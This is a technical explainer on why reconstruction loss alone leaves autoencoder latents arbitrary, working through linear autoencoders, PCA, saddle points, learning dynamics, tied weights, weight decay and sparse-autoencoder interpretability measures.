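# Why Reconstruction Training Alone Gives Autoencoders Trivial or PCA-like Codes, and Which Constraints Give Interpretable Features

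## Autoencoders and what reconstruction loss leaves undetermined

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. An encoder turns the input into a list of numbers (the code), and a decoder turns the code back into an approximation of the input. The code is the useful part, since whoever runs the network already has the original input. Since the 1980s, people have used these codes to compress data and to supply features for tasks such as classification. Researchers who study language models now train autoencoders on a model's internal activity, hoping that single numbers in the code will stand for single concepts. But training only reduces the reconstruction error, and a network can reconstruct its input very well with a code whose individual numbers no one can interpret.

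The simplest version has one layer on each side:

    input x (m numbers)
      → encoder: z = f(Ex + b)
      → code z (k numbers)
      → decoder: Dz + c
      → reconstruction (m numbers)

E and D are matrices of adjustable weights, and the biases b and c are adjustable vectors. The bias c lets the reconstructions centre on the average of the data, and b shifts the level at which each unit of the code responds. The activation function f acts on each number separately. If f returns its input unchanged, the autoencoder is linear. A common nonlinear choice, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative numbers with zero.

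Each unit of the code is called a latent. Each latent has a matching column of D, called its decoder direction, and together these directions form the dictionary. The reconstruction is c plus the sum of the decoder directions, each multiplied by its latent's value. An autoencoder with fewer latents than input dimensions is undercomplete, and one with more is overcomplete. Some designs use tied weights, meaning that the encoder matrix must equal the transpose of the decoder matrix (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped).

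Training adjusts the weights and biases to lower the reconstruction loss, the mean squared distance between an input and its reconstruction.

### Variance and principal components

Whether a given loss is large depends on how spread out the data are. The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means, and it is positive when they tend to rise and fall together. A covariance matrix has the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere.

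If two quantities each have variance 5 and their covariance is 3, their covariance matrix has rows (5, 3) and (3, 5). Multiplying a vector by this matrix usually changes its direction, but some vectors only change in length. These are the eigenvectors, and the factor by which the matrix stretches each one is its eigenvalue. The matrix turns (1, 1) into (8, 8) and (1, −1) into (2, −2), so these eigenvectors have eigenvalues 8 and 2. Each eigenvalue is also the variance of the data along its eigenvector, so the cloud of points is longest along (1, 1), where both quantities rise together, and narrowest along (1, −1). The eigenvalues add up to 10, the total variance of the two quantities.

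Principal component analysis (PCA) uses the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix as new axes, ordered from largest eigenvalue to smallest. These axes are the principal components, the orthogonal directions of largest variance. The first k components span the principal subspace, which has no preferred axes of its own. Similarly, any two crossing lines on a tabletop can serve as axes for locating a point on it.

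Explained variance is one minus the ratio of reconstruction loss to total variance. An autoencoder that keeps only each point's position along (1, 1) loses the variance of 2 perpendicular to that line, out of a total of 10, so its explained variance is 0.8. Explained variance is 0 if the autoencoder always predicts the mean and 1 if it reconstructs the data perfectly.

### The code does not appear in the loss

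The loss compares the input with the reconstruction, so it depends only on the composed map, the encoder followed by the decoder. Changing the encoder to produce a different code, and the decoder to reverse that change, leaves every reconstruction, and therefore the loss, exactly the same.

Suppose an autoencoder for weather-station readings has two latents, one for temperature and one for humidity. If we replace them with their sum and difference, the decoder can still recover temperature as half the sum of the new latents and humidity as half their difference, so no information is lost. But the first latent is now high on hot, humid days and the second on hot, dry ones. The training objective doesn't favour the original pair over this one.

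In the linear case the argument takes one line. Let C be any invertible k × k matrix, which is to say any linear mixing of the latents that another matrix can reverse. Use CE as the encoder and DC⁻¹ as the decoder (with b becoming Cb), and the product is

    (DC⁻¹)(CE) = DE.

*Complex-Valued Autoencoders* (2011) states this as a general invariance under any change of coordinates in the hidden layer. Narrowing the code doesn't remove this invariance, because C also preserves the number of latents. This is why a linear autoencoder finds the principal subspace but not the principal components, as Bhadane, Wagner and Acharya (2021) point out in *Principal Bit Analysis* (the proof comes with the linear case).

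Part of a model is identifiable if the data and the objective determine it, up to harmless changes such as reordering the latents. In an undercomplete linear autoencoder, the composed map from input to reconstruction is normally identifiable, but the individual latents are not. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) therefore treats reconstruction quality and the degree to which information is localized in individual latents as separate quantities.

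Nonlinear networks have the same problem, and *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) extends the lesson to them. If we insert any invertible function between the encoder and decoder, and the decoder undoes it, the loss doesn't change. However, the encoder must be able to compute the altered code. A single ReLU layer can't output the difference of two latents, because that difference is sometimes negative. Reordering and positive rescaling are the only linear mixings that pass through a ReLU intact on every input. The activation function therefore removes some of the freedom in choosing a code, but it doesn't guarantee a unique best code, and a deep encoder can recover much of that freedom.

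Specifying in advance how the code should be distributed is not enough to recover the factors that generated the data. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) proves that when these factors are statistically independent, infinitely many transformations mix every factor with every other while leaving the distributions of the factors and the data unchanged. Recovering the original factors without labels therefore requires assumptions about both the model and the data. The paper adds that real data may well have structure that suitable assumptions could exploit.

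An extra constraint therefore settles the axes only if it penalizes codes that reconstruct equally well differently. Many constraints do this only partly. *PCAE* (2026) notes, for instance, that a uniform penalty on squared weights narrows the freedom in a linear autoencoder from all invertible matrices to rotations and reflections, which still leaves the axes undetermined.

### Copying, finding a subspace and memorising

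A network with a low training loss may have learned to copy its input, found the principal subspace, or memorised its training data, and people often confuse the three. They give different outputs in the earlier example of the two-dimensional cloud when the input is (3, 1), a point that was not in the training data. A network that copies returns (3, 1). A network with one latent that has found the principal subspace returns (2, 2), the nearest point on the long axis. A network that has memorised its training data returns something close to a stored example, which might be (2.4, 1.9) or a point much further from the input.

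An autoencoder can copy its input when the code is at least as wide as the input. Any invertible encoder E, with its inverse as the decoder D, gives zero loss on every possible input, so the latents depend on an arbitrary choice of E. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) point out in the *Autoencoders* chapter of *Deep Learning* that even a linear encoder and decoder can do this without learning anything useful about the data.

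A network that has found the principal subspace has learned the directions in which the data vary most, and it will reconstruct new examples of the same kind about as well as the old ones if the training set was large enough. Only the axes are arbitrary, but they are what someone reads when they inspect latents one at a time.

Memorising ties the network too closely to particular examples. Goodfellow and colleagues imagine an autoencoder whose code is a single number, where a very powerful encoder gives training example i the code i and the decoder looks the example up. They say this doesn't happen in practice, but it shows that a narrow code doesn't in principle prevent memorisation. Less extreme memorisation does happen. In *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders*, Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues (2018) repeatedly fed the output of deep autoencoders back in as input, and the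 sequence almost always settled on a training image.

A network that copies its input and one that has memorised its training examples have the same training loss, because both return every training example exactly. A network with enough capacity to do this is usually called *overparameterised*, the definition used in *How Much Training Data is Memorized in Overparameterized Autoencoders?* (2023). In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) trained networks to reproduce one image of a handwritten 7. Shallow convolutional networks came close to the identity function, while very deep ones output the same 7 for every input. Testing new inputs, including ones quite unlike the training data, reveals the difference. But no test of outputs can distinguish meaningful latent axes from arbitrary ones when the encoder and decoder together compute the same function. That requires examining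 the latents and deciding what would count as success.

### What "interpretable" can mean

Most current measures of success come from work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are usually overcomplete and are trained to keep few latents active on any input. Two measures of this sparsity are L0, the number of non-zero latents on an input, and L1, the sum of their absolute values. The superposition hypothesis motivates the use of SAEs on language models. It holds that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as non-orthogonal directions that are rarely active together. If so, each activation vector would be a sum of a few feature directions, and a good dictionary would list those directions.

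In the strictest sense, a latent is interpretable if it matches a factor that really generated the data. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Each true feature's score is its highest cosine similarity with any decoder direction. Chance matches are weak in high dimensions. The best of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.35 with a given feature, so a match of 0.8 or more is unlikely to be chance. This measure requires knowing the true features, which in practice means using synthetic data.

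In a looser sense, a latent is interpretable if a person, or another model, can describe when it fires. The automated interpretability score tests this with two language models. In the version used in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), one model reads up to 15 passages on which the latent fires most strongly and writes a short description. A second model gets the description and 100 further passages, half of which activate the latent, and predicts which ones do. The score is the share it gets right, so guessing scores about 0.5. Model judges seem to be a tolerable substitute for people here. *C²R* (2026) reports a user study in which GPT-5-mini matched human judgements 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. The descriptions are less secure, because the strongest activating examples show what tends to accompany a latent's firing, and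 *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that they don't establish what causes it.

The remaining sense is causal, meaning that changing the latent should change the model's behaviour as the description predicts. In steering, the experimenter adds a multiple of the latent's decoder direction to the model's activations while it generates text. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge model to rate the resulting text from 0 to 2 on whether the concept appears, whether the text still follows the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so one poor rating lowers it sharply.

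These measures are likely to disagree because they examine different parts of the system. Cosine similarity concerns the decoder direction, a description of when a latent fires concerns the encoder, and steering depends on both the decoder direction and how the rest of the language model uses it. In the weather example, the first two measures disagree because "muggy" is a good description of a latent that mixes two underlying factors.

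Experiments support this. Korznikov and colleagues trained four kinds of SAE on synthetic data with 3,200 known features of very unequal frequency. All four reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, while the fourth recovered 43%. They also trained SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, with each decoder direction kept within a cosine of 0.8 of its random starting value. One of these scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for the same design without the restriction. The directions could still turn by about 37 degrees, so they weren't purely random, and the encoder was free to learn. Even so, a high interpretability score is weak evidence that the decoder has found the model's own features.

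How well features can be described is also only weakly related to how well they steer a model. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) used steering to test descriptions written from activating inputs, and found that they fail to capture the feature's causal effect on outputs. Wang and colleagues scored 90 SAEs on three language models for describability and steering, and found a rank correlation of about 0.30 between the two scores. In a random pair of these SAEs, the more describable one is also better for steering roughly 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Because they compared whole SAEs, this result doesn't show how the two properties relate in individual latents. When they selected the latents whose amplification most changed the model's next-token predictions, the resulting improvement in each SAE's steering had almost no association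 with its describability.

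## The linear autoencoder: the principal subspace without the principal components

For a linear autoencoder with a narrow code, we can work out everything that the reconstruction loss determines. In *Auto-association by multilayer perceptrons and singular value decomposition*, Bourlard and Kamp (1988) showed that the singular value decomposition gives the best weights directly, without training. In *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, Baldi and Hornik (1989) described every setting of the weights at which the gradient of the loss is zero. Training finds the principal subspace, but the loss doesn't determine the axes within it.

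An example with three-dimensional inputs is enough to show the whole argument. Suppose the inputs' principal components are the perpendicular unit vectors u₁, u₂ and u₃, with variances 9, 4 and 1, for a total variance of 14. The autoencoder has two latents, so k = 2. An input has uncorrelated coordinates x₁, x₂ and x₃ along the three components, measured from the mean.

### The biases subtract the mean

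The reconstruction is D(Ex + b) + c, which expands to DEx + (Db + c). The two biases therefore matter only through the single vector Db + c. For a given product DE, the best choice of that vector is the average of whatever DEx fails to reproduce, because the average is the constant with the smallest mean squared distance to a set of points. If x̄ is the mean input, this average is x̄ − DEx̄, and the reconstruction error becomes

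    (x − x̄) − DE(x − x̄).

This is the error of an autoencoder without biases on data with the mean subtracted. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues derive this result in an appendix to *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) and credit it to Bourlard and Kamp. From here on, we assume the data have mean zero and omit the biases.

The loss doesn't determine the encoder bias b, because the decoder bias c can cancel whatever b adds. We could raise the first latent by 100 on every input and adjust c to keep the loss the same. So whether a latent is zero or positive on some input has no meaning in a linear autoencoder.

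### The best plane

The product DE passes each input through only k numbers, so its rank is at most k for any weights, and its outputs lie in a subspace of at most k dimensions. In the example, all the reconstructions lie on a plane through the origin, and training determines the plane and the point on it that represents each input.

The point is easy. The best reconstruction on a given plane is the nearest point, which is the orthogonal projection of the input. If the columns of D span the plane, the encoder that produces this projection is

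    E = (DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀ,

known as the pseudoinverse of D. Plaut (2018), in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders*, follows the same route: once the encoder is the pseudoinverse of the decoder, the loss depends on the decoder alone, and only through the space that its columns span.

That leaves the choice of plane. The error of an orthogonal projection points along the plane's normal, the unit vector perpendicular to it. If the normal has coordinates n₁, n₂ and n₃ along the principal components, the loss is the variance of the data in that direction:

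    loss = 9n₁² + 4n₂² + n₃²,   with n₁² + n₂² + n₃² = 1.

This is a weighted average of 9, 4 and 1. Its minimum is 1, reached only when the normal is u₃, so the best plane is the one through u₁ and u₂. The plane through u₁ and u₃ has loss 4, and the plane through u₂ and u₃ has loss 9.

The same argument works in any number of dimensions. Let pᵢ be the squared length of the projection of uᵢ onto the chosen k-dimensional subspace. Each pᵢ lies between 0 and 1, they add up to k, and the loss is the sum of λᵢ(1 − pᵢ), where λᵢ is the variance along uᵢ. The loss is smallest when pᵢ is 1 for the k largest variances and 0 for the rest. The Eckart–Young theorem of 1936 is more general. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces of decreasing size, where the sizes are called singular values. By the theorem, keeping the k largest pieces gives the closest matrix of rank k in squared error. Applied to a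 matrix of centred data, this means the best DE is the orthogonal projection onto the subspace spanned by the first k principal components.

The map from input to reconstruction is unique as long as the k-th and (k + 1)-th variances differ and the data vary in every direction. For new data, Baldi and Hornik point out that the distance between an input and its reconstruction is exactly the input's distance from the principal subspace.

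### Mixing the latents

The obvious weights for the example have u₁ and u₂ as the rows of E and as the columns of D. The two latents are then x₁ and x₂, the coordinates along the principal components. Replacing E by GE and D by DG⁻¹, for any invertible k × k matrix G, mixes the latents but leaves every reconstruction unchanged, because G⁻¹ and G cancel in the product. *PCAE* states the classical result that a pair of weight matrices is optimal if and only if it comes from the principal components by such a replacement.

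Let G have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). The table shows how both versions of the network process the input with coordinates (6, 2, 1).

| | Principal components as latents | After mixing with G |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder rows | u₁ and u₂ | u₁ + u₂ and u₂ |
| Decoder columns | u₁ and u₂ | u₁ and u₂ − u₁ |
| Code for (6, 2, 1) | 6 and 2 | 8 and 2 |
| Reconstruction | 6u₁ + 2u₂ | 8u₁ + 2(u₂ − u₁) = 6u₁ + 2u₂ |
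| Loss | 1 | 1 |
| Variances of the latents | 9 and 4 | 13 and 4 |
| Correlation between the latents | 0 | 0.55 |
| Loss with latent 1 set to zero | 10 | 14 |
| Loss with latent 2 set to zero | 5 | 9 |

The second latent equals x₂ on every input in both networks, so any description of when it is high or low fits both equally well. But its decoder direction is u₂ in the first network and u₂ − u₁ in the second. Increasing it therefore moves the output along u₂ in both networks, but in the second it also moves the output backwards along u₁. Always predicting the mean gives a loss of 14. Using only the second latent, with the first set to zero, lowers the loss to 10 in the first network but leaves it at 14 in the second.

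Increasing the upper-right entry of G widens the angle between the first latent's encoder and decoder directions. If G has rows (1, 10) and (0, 1), the encoder row is u₁ + 10u₂, which is almost parallel to u₂, while the decoder column is still u₁. The angle between them is about 84 degrees, and the loss is still 1.

In this sense, a single latent of an unregularised linear autoencoder has no meaning of its own. The data and the loss determine only what the latents do together, not what any one latent responds to, what it contributes to the output, how much it varies or how much worse the reconstruction would be without it. In the example, no latent in any optimal network responds to u₃ or contributes to it, and the two latents together always carry x₁ and x₂.

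With one latent, G is a single number that can rescale the latent or flip its sign, but there is no other latent to mix it with. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) proves that in this case every best weight vector is a leading eigenvector of the covariance. When k is 2 or more, G can mix the latents, so the best weight vectors need not be eigenvectors.

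### What the mixing costs in practice

Plaut lists four properties of principal components that a general basis of the same subspace lacks. The components are unique, their coordinates are uncorrelated, they are ordered by variance, and they are nested, meaning that the best solution with two components contains the best solution with one. In the example, nesting means that if the latents are the principal components, we can delete the second and still have the best possible one-latent autoencoder, with loss 5. After mixing, deleting the second latent leaves a loss of 9. Refitting the decoder to the surviving latent only lowers the loss to about 6.5, because that latent encodes u₁ + u₂ instead of u₁.

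His experiment on images shows the same thing at a realistic size. He trained a linear autoencoder with 16 latents on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. Displayed as images, the decoder columns looked entirely different from the first 16 principal components, and projecting the data onto them gave correlated coordinates. This happened even though he penalised large weights, which restricts the possible mixing to rotations and reflections.

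The axes can't be recovered from the product DE alone either, even though it is unique. DE is a projection, so it returns every vector in its plane unchanged, including u₁, u₂ and 0.6u₁ + 0.8u₂. It therefore contains no information about the data varying more along u₁ than along u₂. Kunin and colleagues checked this on synthetic data with 20 dimensions, using 10 latents. The singular vectors of the trained product matched the principal directions when they trained with a penalty on the weights, but not when they trained on reconstruction loss alone.

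The missing information is in the data, so anyone who has both the data and the trained network can recover the axes by running PCA on the reconstructions. In the example, the reconstructions have variance 9 along u₁ and 4 along u₂, so PCA finds both axes, though the autoencoder itself has found only the plane. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (Bao, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) similarly notes that once training has found the subspace, a decomposition in the small latent space should in principle be enough to recover the axes.

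The mixing also changes how similar codes are to each other. Take the inputs 3u₁ and 3u₂. With the principal components as latents, their codes are (3, 0) and (0, 3), which have a cosine similarity of 0. After mixing with the first G, the codes are (3, 0) and (3, 3), which have a cosine similarity of about 0.71. A researcher who groups inputs by code similarity could therefore get different groups from two networks with identical outputs.

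Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied this for two-layer linear networks in general. They derived formulas for all the weights that solve a given task. As an illustration, they picked a solution whose hidden representations of the items in a dataset trace the outline of an elephant, yet whose outputs are as good as any other solution's. Their theorems assume a hidden layer at least as wide as the input or the output, which a narrow autoencoder doesn't have. In a narrow autoencoder, G can stretch, shear and rotate the principal component coordinates, but it can't rearrange the points into an arbitrary shape.

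Braun and colleagues also found that neither low error on new data nor robustness to noise in the inputs forces a network to use representations that reflect the task, which helps explain why better testing wouldn't settle the matter. In the narrow linear autoencoder, this is because every choice of G gives the same output for every input, noisy or not. However, they show that robustness to noise in the weights does restrict the representations, and the example suggests why. With the lopsided G, the first latent has a variance of 409 instead of 9, so a small error in its decoder column produces a large error in the output.

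### Every other resting point is a saddle

The results so far describe the best weights, which gradient descent might not reach. The loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the encoder when the decoder is fixed, and in the decoder when the encoder is fixed, but not in both together. Such a function can have poor local minima, where every small change increases the loss even though much better weights exist elsewhere.

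Baldi and Hornik proved that the linear autoencoder's loss has no local minima that aren't global, assuming that the covariance matrix is invertible and has distinct eigenvalues. They showed that at every critical point, where the gradient is zero, DE is a projection onto a subspace spanned by at most k of the principal components. There are "m choose k" ways to pick exactly k, which makes three planes in the example and more than 10³² subspaces for data with 784 dimensions and a code of 16. Only the subspace spanned by the k components with the largest eigenvalues gives a minimum. All the other critical points are saddle points, from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

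Their proof tilts the subspace slightly. Start from the plane through u₁ and u₃, where the loss is 4, and rotate u₃ towards u₂ by an angle θ. The loss becomes

    4 cos²θ + sin²θ = 4 − 3 sin²θ,

which is below 4 for any small tilt. Rotating u₁ towards u₂ instead gives 4 + 5 sin²θ, so the loss rises that way. The plane through u₂ and u₃ is the worst plane of all, and every tilt improves it. It still isn't a local maximum in the space of weights, because the encoder is already the best one for that decoder, and changing the encoder alone makes the loss go up.

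A network may also leave latents idle, which adds four more kinds of critical point to the example. Kunin and colleagues give a formula for the number of independent downhill directions at each critical point. These directions either replace a component in use with an unused one that has more variance or assign an unused component to an idle latent.

| Components in use | Loss | Explained variance | Downhill directions |
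|---|---|---|---|
| none | 14 | 0 | 6 |
| u₃ | 13 | 0.07 | 4 |
| u₂ | 10 | 0.29 | 3 |
| u₂ and u₃ | 9 | 0.36 | 2 |
| u₁ | 5 | 0.64 | 2 |
| u₁ and u₃ | 4 | 0.71 | 1 |
| u₁ and u₂ | 1 | 0.93 | 0 |

Saddles with lower loss have fewer directions along which the loss decreases. Baldi noted this pattern in a related conference paper and warned that it makes the better saddles harder to escape. At a minimum, no such directions remain. The example network has 12 weights, and from any minimum the loss rises along eight independent directions and stays flat along the other four, one for each entry of G. The minima form a surface of equal loss, so the loss has no gradient to move the weights along it.

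*Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) extended the main result to linear networks of any depth and width, showing that every local minimum is global. But deeper networks can have saddles with no direction of downward curvature, where the surface is flatter and an optimiser could stay longer.

Kunin and colleagues conclude that gradient descent with a small enough step reaches a global minimum from any starting point. That is slightly too strong, since a network whose weights are all exactly zero has zero gradient and never moves, but random starting weights avoid such points. A more serious exception arises when the data have a nontrivial null space, meaning directions in which they don't vary, a case the classical theorems exclude. *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders* (2026), which follows the training of large networks with a comparatively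 narrow code, reports that training can approach the PCA solution, but that with such a null space and large enough initial weights it can become trapped away from that solution.

### Large variances first

When training starts from small weights, it picks up the components roughly in order of variance. To see why, follow a single component with variance λ. Suppose one latent responds to it with encoder weight a and returns it with decoder weight d. The network then recovers a share w = ad of the component, and the component's contribution to the loss is λ(1 − w)². Gradient descent changes a at a rate proportional to λ(1 − w)d, and d at a rate proportional to λ(1 − w)a. If the two weights start out equal, then in suitable units of time

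    dw/dt = 2λw(1 − w).

Growth is slow at first because each weight's gradient contains the other weight and both are small. It speeds up as the weights grow, then slows again as w approaches 1. The curve is S-shaped, and the time to reach any given height is inversely proportional to λ. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) derives such curves for linear networks, and *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) restates the inverse relation for networks with a narrow hidden layer and small positive starting values.

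If every component in the example starts with w = 0.001, the network will have recovered about 2% of u₂ and 0.2% of u₃ when it has recovered half of u₁. In a model with a single matrix W in place of DE, the equation is dw/dt = λ(1 − w), so growth doesn't depend on the size of a second weight. When this model has recovered half of u₁, it has also recovered 27% of u₂ and 7% of u₃. The variances set the order in both cases, but having two layers separates the components into distinct steps.

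*Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks* (2019) tests this on an autoencoder, using 1,000 points in 20 dimensions generated from five hidden factors with variances 4, 2, 1, ½ and ¼, plus a little noise. The two-layer network learned in very nearly discrete steps, adding one component at each step, while the one-layer model did not.

In the three-dimensional example, the loss would start near 14, drop to about 5 when the network has learned u₁, and drop to 1 when it has also learned u₂. These are the values in the table for no components, u₁ alone and the best plane. The network never learns the third component because u₁ and u₂ take up both latents.

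The steps belong to the network as a whole, not to individual latents. While the weights are still small, u₁ grows at the same rate in both latents, so the random starting weights set the proportions. If those proportions are 0.8 to 0.6, the network might end up with encoder rows 0.8u₁ − 0.6u₂ and 0.6u₁ + 0.8u₂, and the same vectors as decoder columns. The loss is 1. The latents have a correlation of 0.37 and variances of 7.2 and 5.8, instead of the 9 and 4 they would have if the first latent learned u₁ and the second learned u₂.

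Baldi and Hornik predicted that the mixing matrix found by training would look rather "random", and offered this as the main reason why people who had run earlier simulations hadn't noticed the connection with PCA. It also explained why the work in those simulations seemed to be spread evenly over the hidden units. *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders* (2022) finds the same mixing partway through training, in a network with three sigmoid latents (units whose output follows an S-shaped function of their input). It identifies plateaus in the loss as points at which the network has learned a rotation of the leading components.

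The one weakness of the formula for w is that it treats each component separately from the start, whereas components interfere with one another early in training when the starting weights are random. Exact solutions for linear autoencoders, including the one in *Learning Dynamics of Linear Denoising Autoencoders* (2018), likewise assume starting weights that line up with the data's principal directions. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* compares its formula with linear networks started at random and finds it a reasonable approximation, so the formula seems to give the right order of learning even where its exact timing is off.

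### When the variances are equal

PCA can also fail to determine its axes. Suppose the variances in the example were 9, 9 and 1. The data would spread equally in every direction of the plane through u₁ and u₂, so any two perpendicular unit vectors in that plane would be eigenvectors with eigenvalue 9. A PCA program would still return two axes, but its choice would be arbitrary. The plane would still be determined, and the autoencoder would find it with a loss of 1.

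When variances tie at the cut-off, even the optimal subspace is not unique. With variances 9, 4 and 4 and two latents, every plane that contains u₁ gives the minimum loss of 4. The network must learn u₁, but the plane's other direction can be u₂, u₃ or any combination of them.

Real data rarely produce exact ties, but near ties have similar effects. With variances 9, 4 and 3.9, the plane through u₁ and u₂ has a loss of 3.9 and explains 76.9% of the variance, while the plane through u₁ and u₃ has a loss of 4 and explains 76.3%. A slightly different sample could reverse which plane has the lower loss. Training would also take a long time to converge to the better plane, because the weights' components along u₂ and u₃ would grow at almost the same rate.

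Bao and colleagues therefore assume distinct variances before asking whether a network can recover the components. Penalties that treat the latents unequally can stop the network from mixing them, but only by tying each latent to a component with a distinct variance. If the variances are 9, 9 and 1, the first two components have the same variance, so no such penalty can determine the correct axes for them.

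## Tied weights, weight decay and ordering in linear autoencoders

Mixing the latents of a linear autoencoder with any invertible matrix G leaves its reconstruction loss unchanged if the decoder reverses the mixing. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (2025) explains that an equal penalty on all the weights reduces this freedom to rotations, while unequal penalties give the ordered principal components. Tying the weights restricts the latents in much the same way as an equal penalty. A variational autoencoder can also fix the axes by adding noise to the code.

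The example again has two latents and three components with variances 9, 4 and 1. Below, v is a component's variance and λ is the strength of a penalty.

### Tied weights

With tied weights, E = Dᵀ. Replacing E by GE and D by DG⁻¹ preserves this relation only if G⁻¹ = Gᵀ, which means G is a rotation or a reflection.

Tying the weights doesn't raise the lowest possible loss. The best map from input to reconstruction is the projection onto the principal subspace, and tied weights can produce it because its matrix is symmetric. *Diagonal Attenuation* (2026) gives the general form of a tied map, which multiplies the input by a non-negative gain along each of at most k perpendicular directions. The best gains here are all 1, so the decoder columns must be perpendicular unit vectors.

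Tied weights exclude the lopsided networks of the previous section, in which one latent's encoder and decoder directions were 84 degrees apart. They also make code similarity meaningful, because a rotation preserves lengths and angles. In every optimal network, the codes for 3u₁ and 3u₂ now have a cosine similarity of 0. The individual latents are still arbitrary, because the rotated network from the previous section, with directions 0.8u₁ − 0.6u₂ and 0.6u₁ + 0.8u₂, also has tied weights.

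Tying can also stop training from reaching the minimum. Suppose a tied network has one latent with weight vector w, so that it reconstructs x as w(w·x). Compared with always outputting zero, the latent changes the loss by

    (|w|² − 2) × variance of w·x.

If |w|² is below 2, the latent lowers the loss. Gradient descent then turns w towards the directions in which the data vary most and brings |w|² towards 1, its best value. If |w|² is above 2, the latent overshoots so far that outputting zero would give a lower loss. Gradient descent then shortens w and turns it away from the directions in which the data vary. When the data vary in every direction, w can't turn away completely, so it keeps shrinking until |w|² falls below 2. But when the training data lack some directions, w can settle among those while |w|² is still above 2. The latent then outputs zero on every training input, and any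 small turn back towards the data raises the loss.

*A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders* works out when this happens in large tied networks with comparatively few latents. Let κ be the initial squared length of each latent's weight vector, and let q be the fraction of directions in which the training data don't vary. Training gets stuck when

    κ > 2   and   κ²q² / (κ − 1) > 4.

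If half the directions are missing, κ must exceed about 14.9 for this to happen. If 90% are missing, as with Gaussian data that have ten times as many dimensions as training examples, about 3.5 is enough. Starting weights with variance 1/m, a common choice, give κ ≈ 1, which is too small for this to happen at any q.

The stuck networks sit at local minima that aren't global. Kawaguchi's theorem doesn't cover tied weights, so these minima don't contradict it. Simulations on small CIFAR-10 photographs agreed well with the predicted curves. However, the convergence proof covers only a fixed training time as the network grows, and finite networks started exactly at the threshold eventually departed from the prediction.

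### An equal penalty on all weights

An L2 penalty (weight decay) adds the squared weights to the objective:

    reconstruction loss + λ(‖E‖² + ‖D‖²),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. With the principal components as latents, the example network has a sum of squares of 4. Mixing them with the matrix whose rows are (1, 1) and (0, 1) raises it to 6, and replacing the upper-right 1 by 10 raises it to 204. Rotations leave it at 4. The penalty therefore makes lopsided mixtures expensive but has no effect on the choice among rotations.

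Kunin and colleagues proved that this penalty makes the encoder and decoder transposes of each other at every critical point, including the saddles. The proof of this transpose theorem is short. Let S be the covariance matrix of the data and let C = (I − DE)S. Setting both gradients to zero gives

    DᵀC = λE   and   CEᵀ = λD.

Multiplying the second equation on the right by Dᵀ and rearranging gives

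    C = (I − DE)S(I − DE)ᵀ + λDDᵀ.

The first term is the covariance of the reconstruction errors, and the second is a matrix times its own transpose. Both are symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, so C is too. The transpose of the second equation is then EC = λDᵀ, and subtracting it from the first leaves

    (E − Dᵀ)(C + λI) = 0.

Every eigenvalue of C + λI is at least λ, so this matrix is invertible and E − Dᵀ must be zero. This argument fails if λ is 0, because C can have zero eigenvalues.

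The penalty also removes the trap described above, because it keeps shrinking weights that contribute nothing to the reconstruction.

Without a penalty, nothing makes the encoder and decoder equal in size. Under gradient descent with vanishingly small steps, the imbalance DᵀD − EEᵀ keeps its starting value throughout training. *Broken scale symmetries in undercomplete linear autoencoders* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that the imbalance grows with ordinary steps on small random batches. Once the network has found the principal subspace, its reconstruction errors are perpendicular to that subspace, so the encoder's gradient is exactly zero on every batch. The decoder's gradient averages to zero over all the data but not within a single batch. Each step therefore adds a little to the decoder's side of the imbalance, and the decoder slowly grows while the encoder shrinks, with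 almost no change in the function the network computes. For Gaussian data, the drift along each component depends on that component's variance times the total variance outside the subspace, and these products are 9 and 4 in the example. The growth stops only when the decoder is so large that training is close to unstable.

### Shrinkage, and how to recover the components

Because the penalty makes E and D transposes, a component with variance v has the same weight a in both. The network returns a share w = a² of it, at a total cost of

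    v(1 − w)² + 2λw.

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives w = 1 − λ/v. If v is below λ, this would be negative, and the best possible share is zero. An L2 penalty therefore shrinks components with small variance the most, and deletes those with variance below λ. (Kunin and colleagues sum the loss over the training examples instead of averaging it, so their threshold applies to the number of examples times v.)

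With λ = 1, the network returns 8/9 of u₁ and 3/4 of u₂. It reconstructs the input (6, 2, 1) as 5.33u₁ + 1.5u₂, whereas the unpenalised network gave 6u₁ + 2u₂. The reconstruction loss rises from 1 to 1.36, and explained variance falls from 0.93 to 0.90. Adding a third latent wouldn't help, because the variance of u₃ is no greater than λ. If λ were 5, the penalty would remove u₂ as well, and neither latent would respond to anything but u₁.

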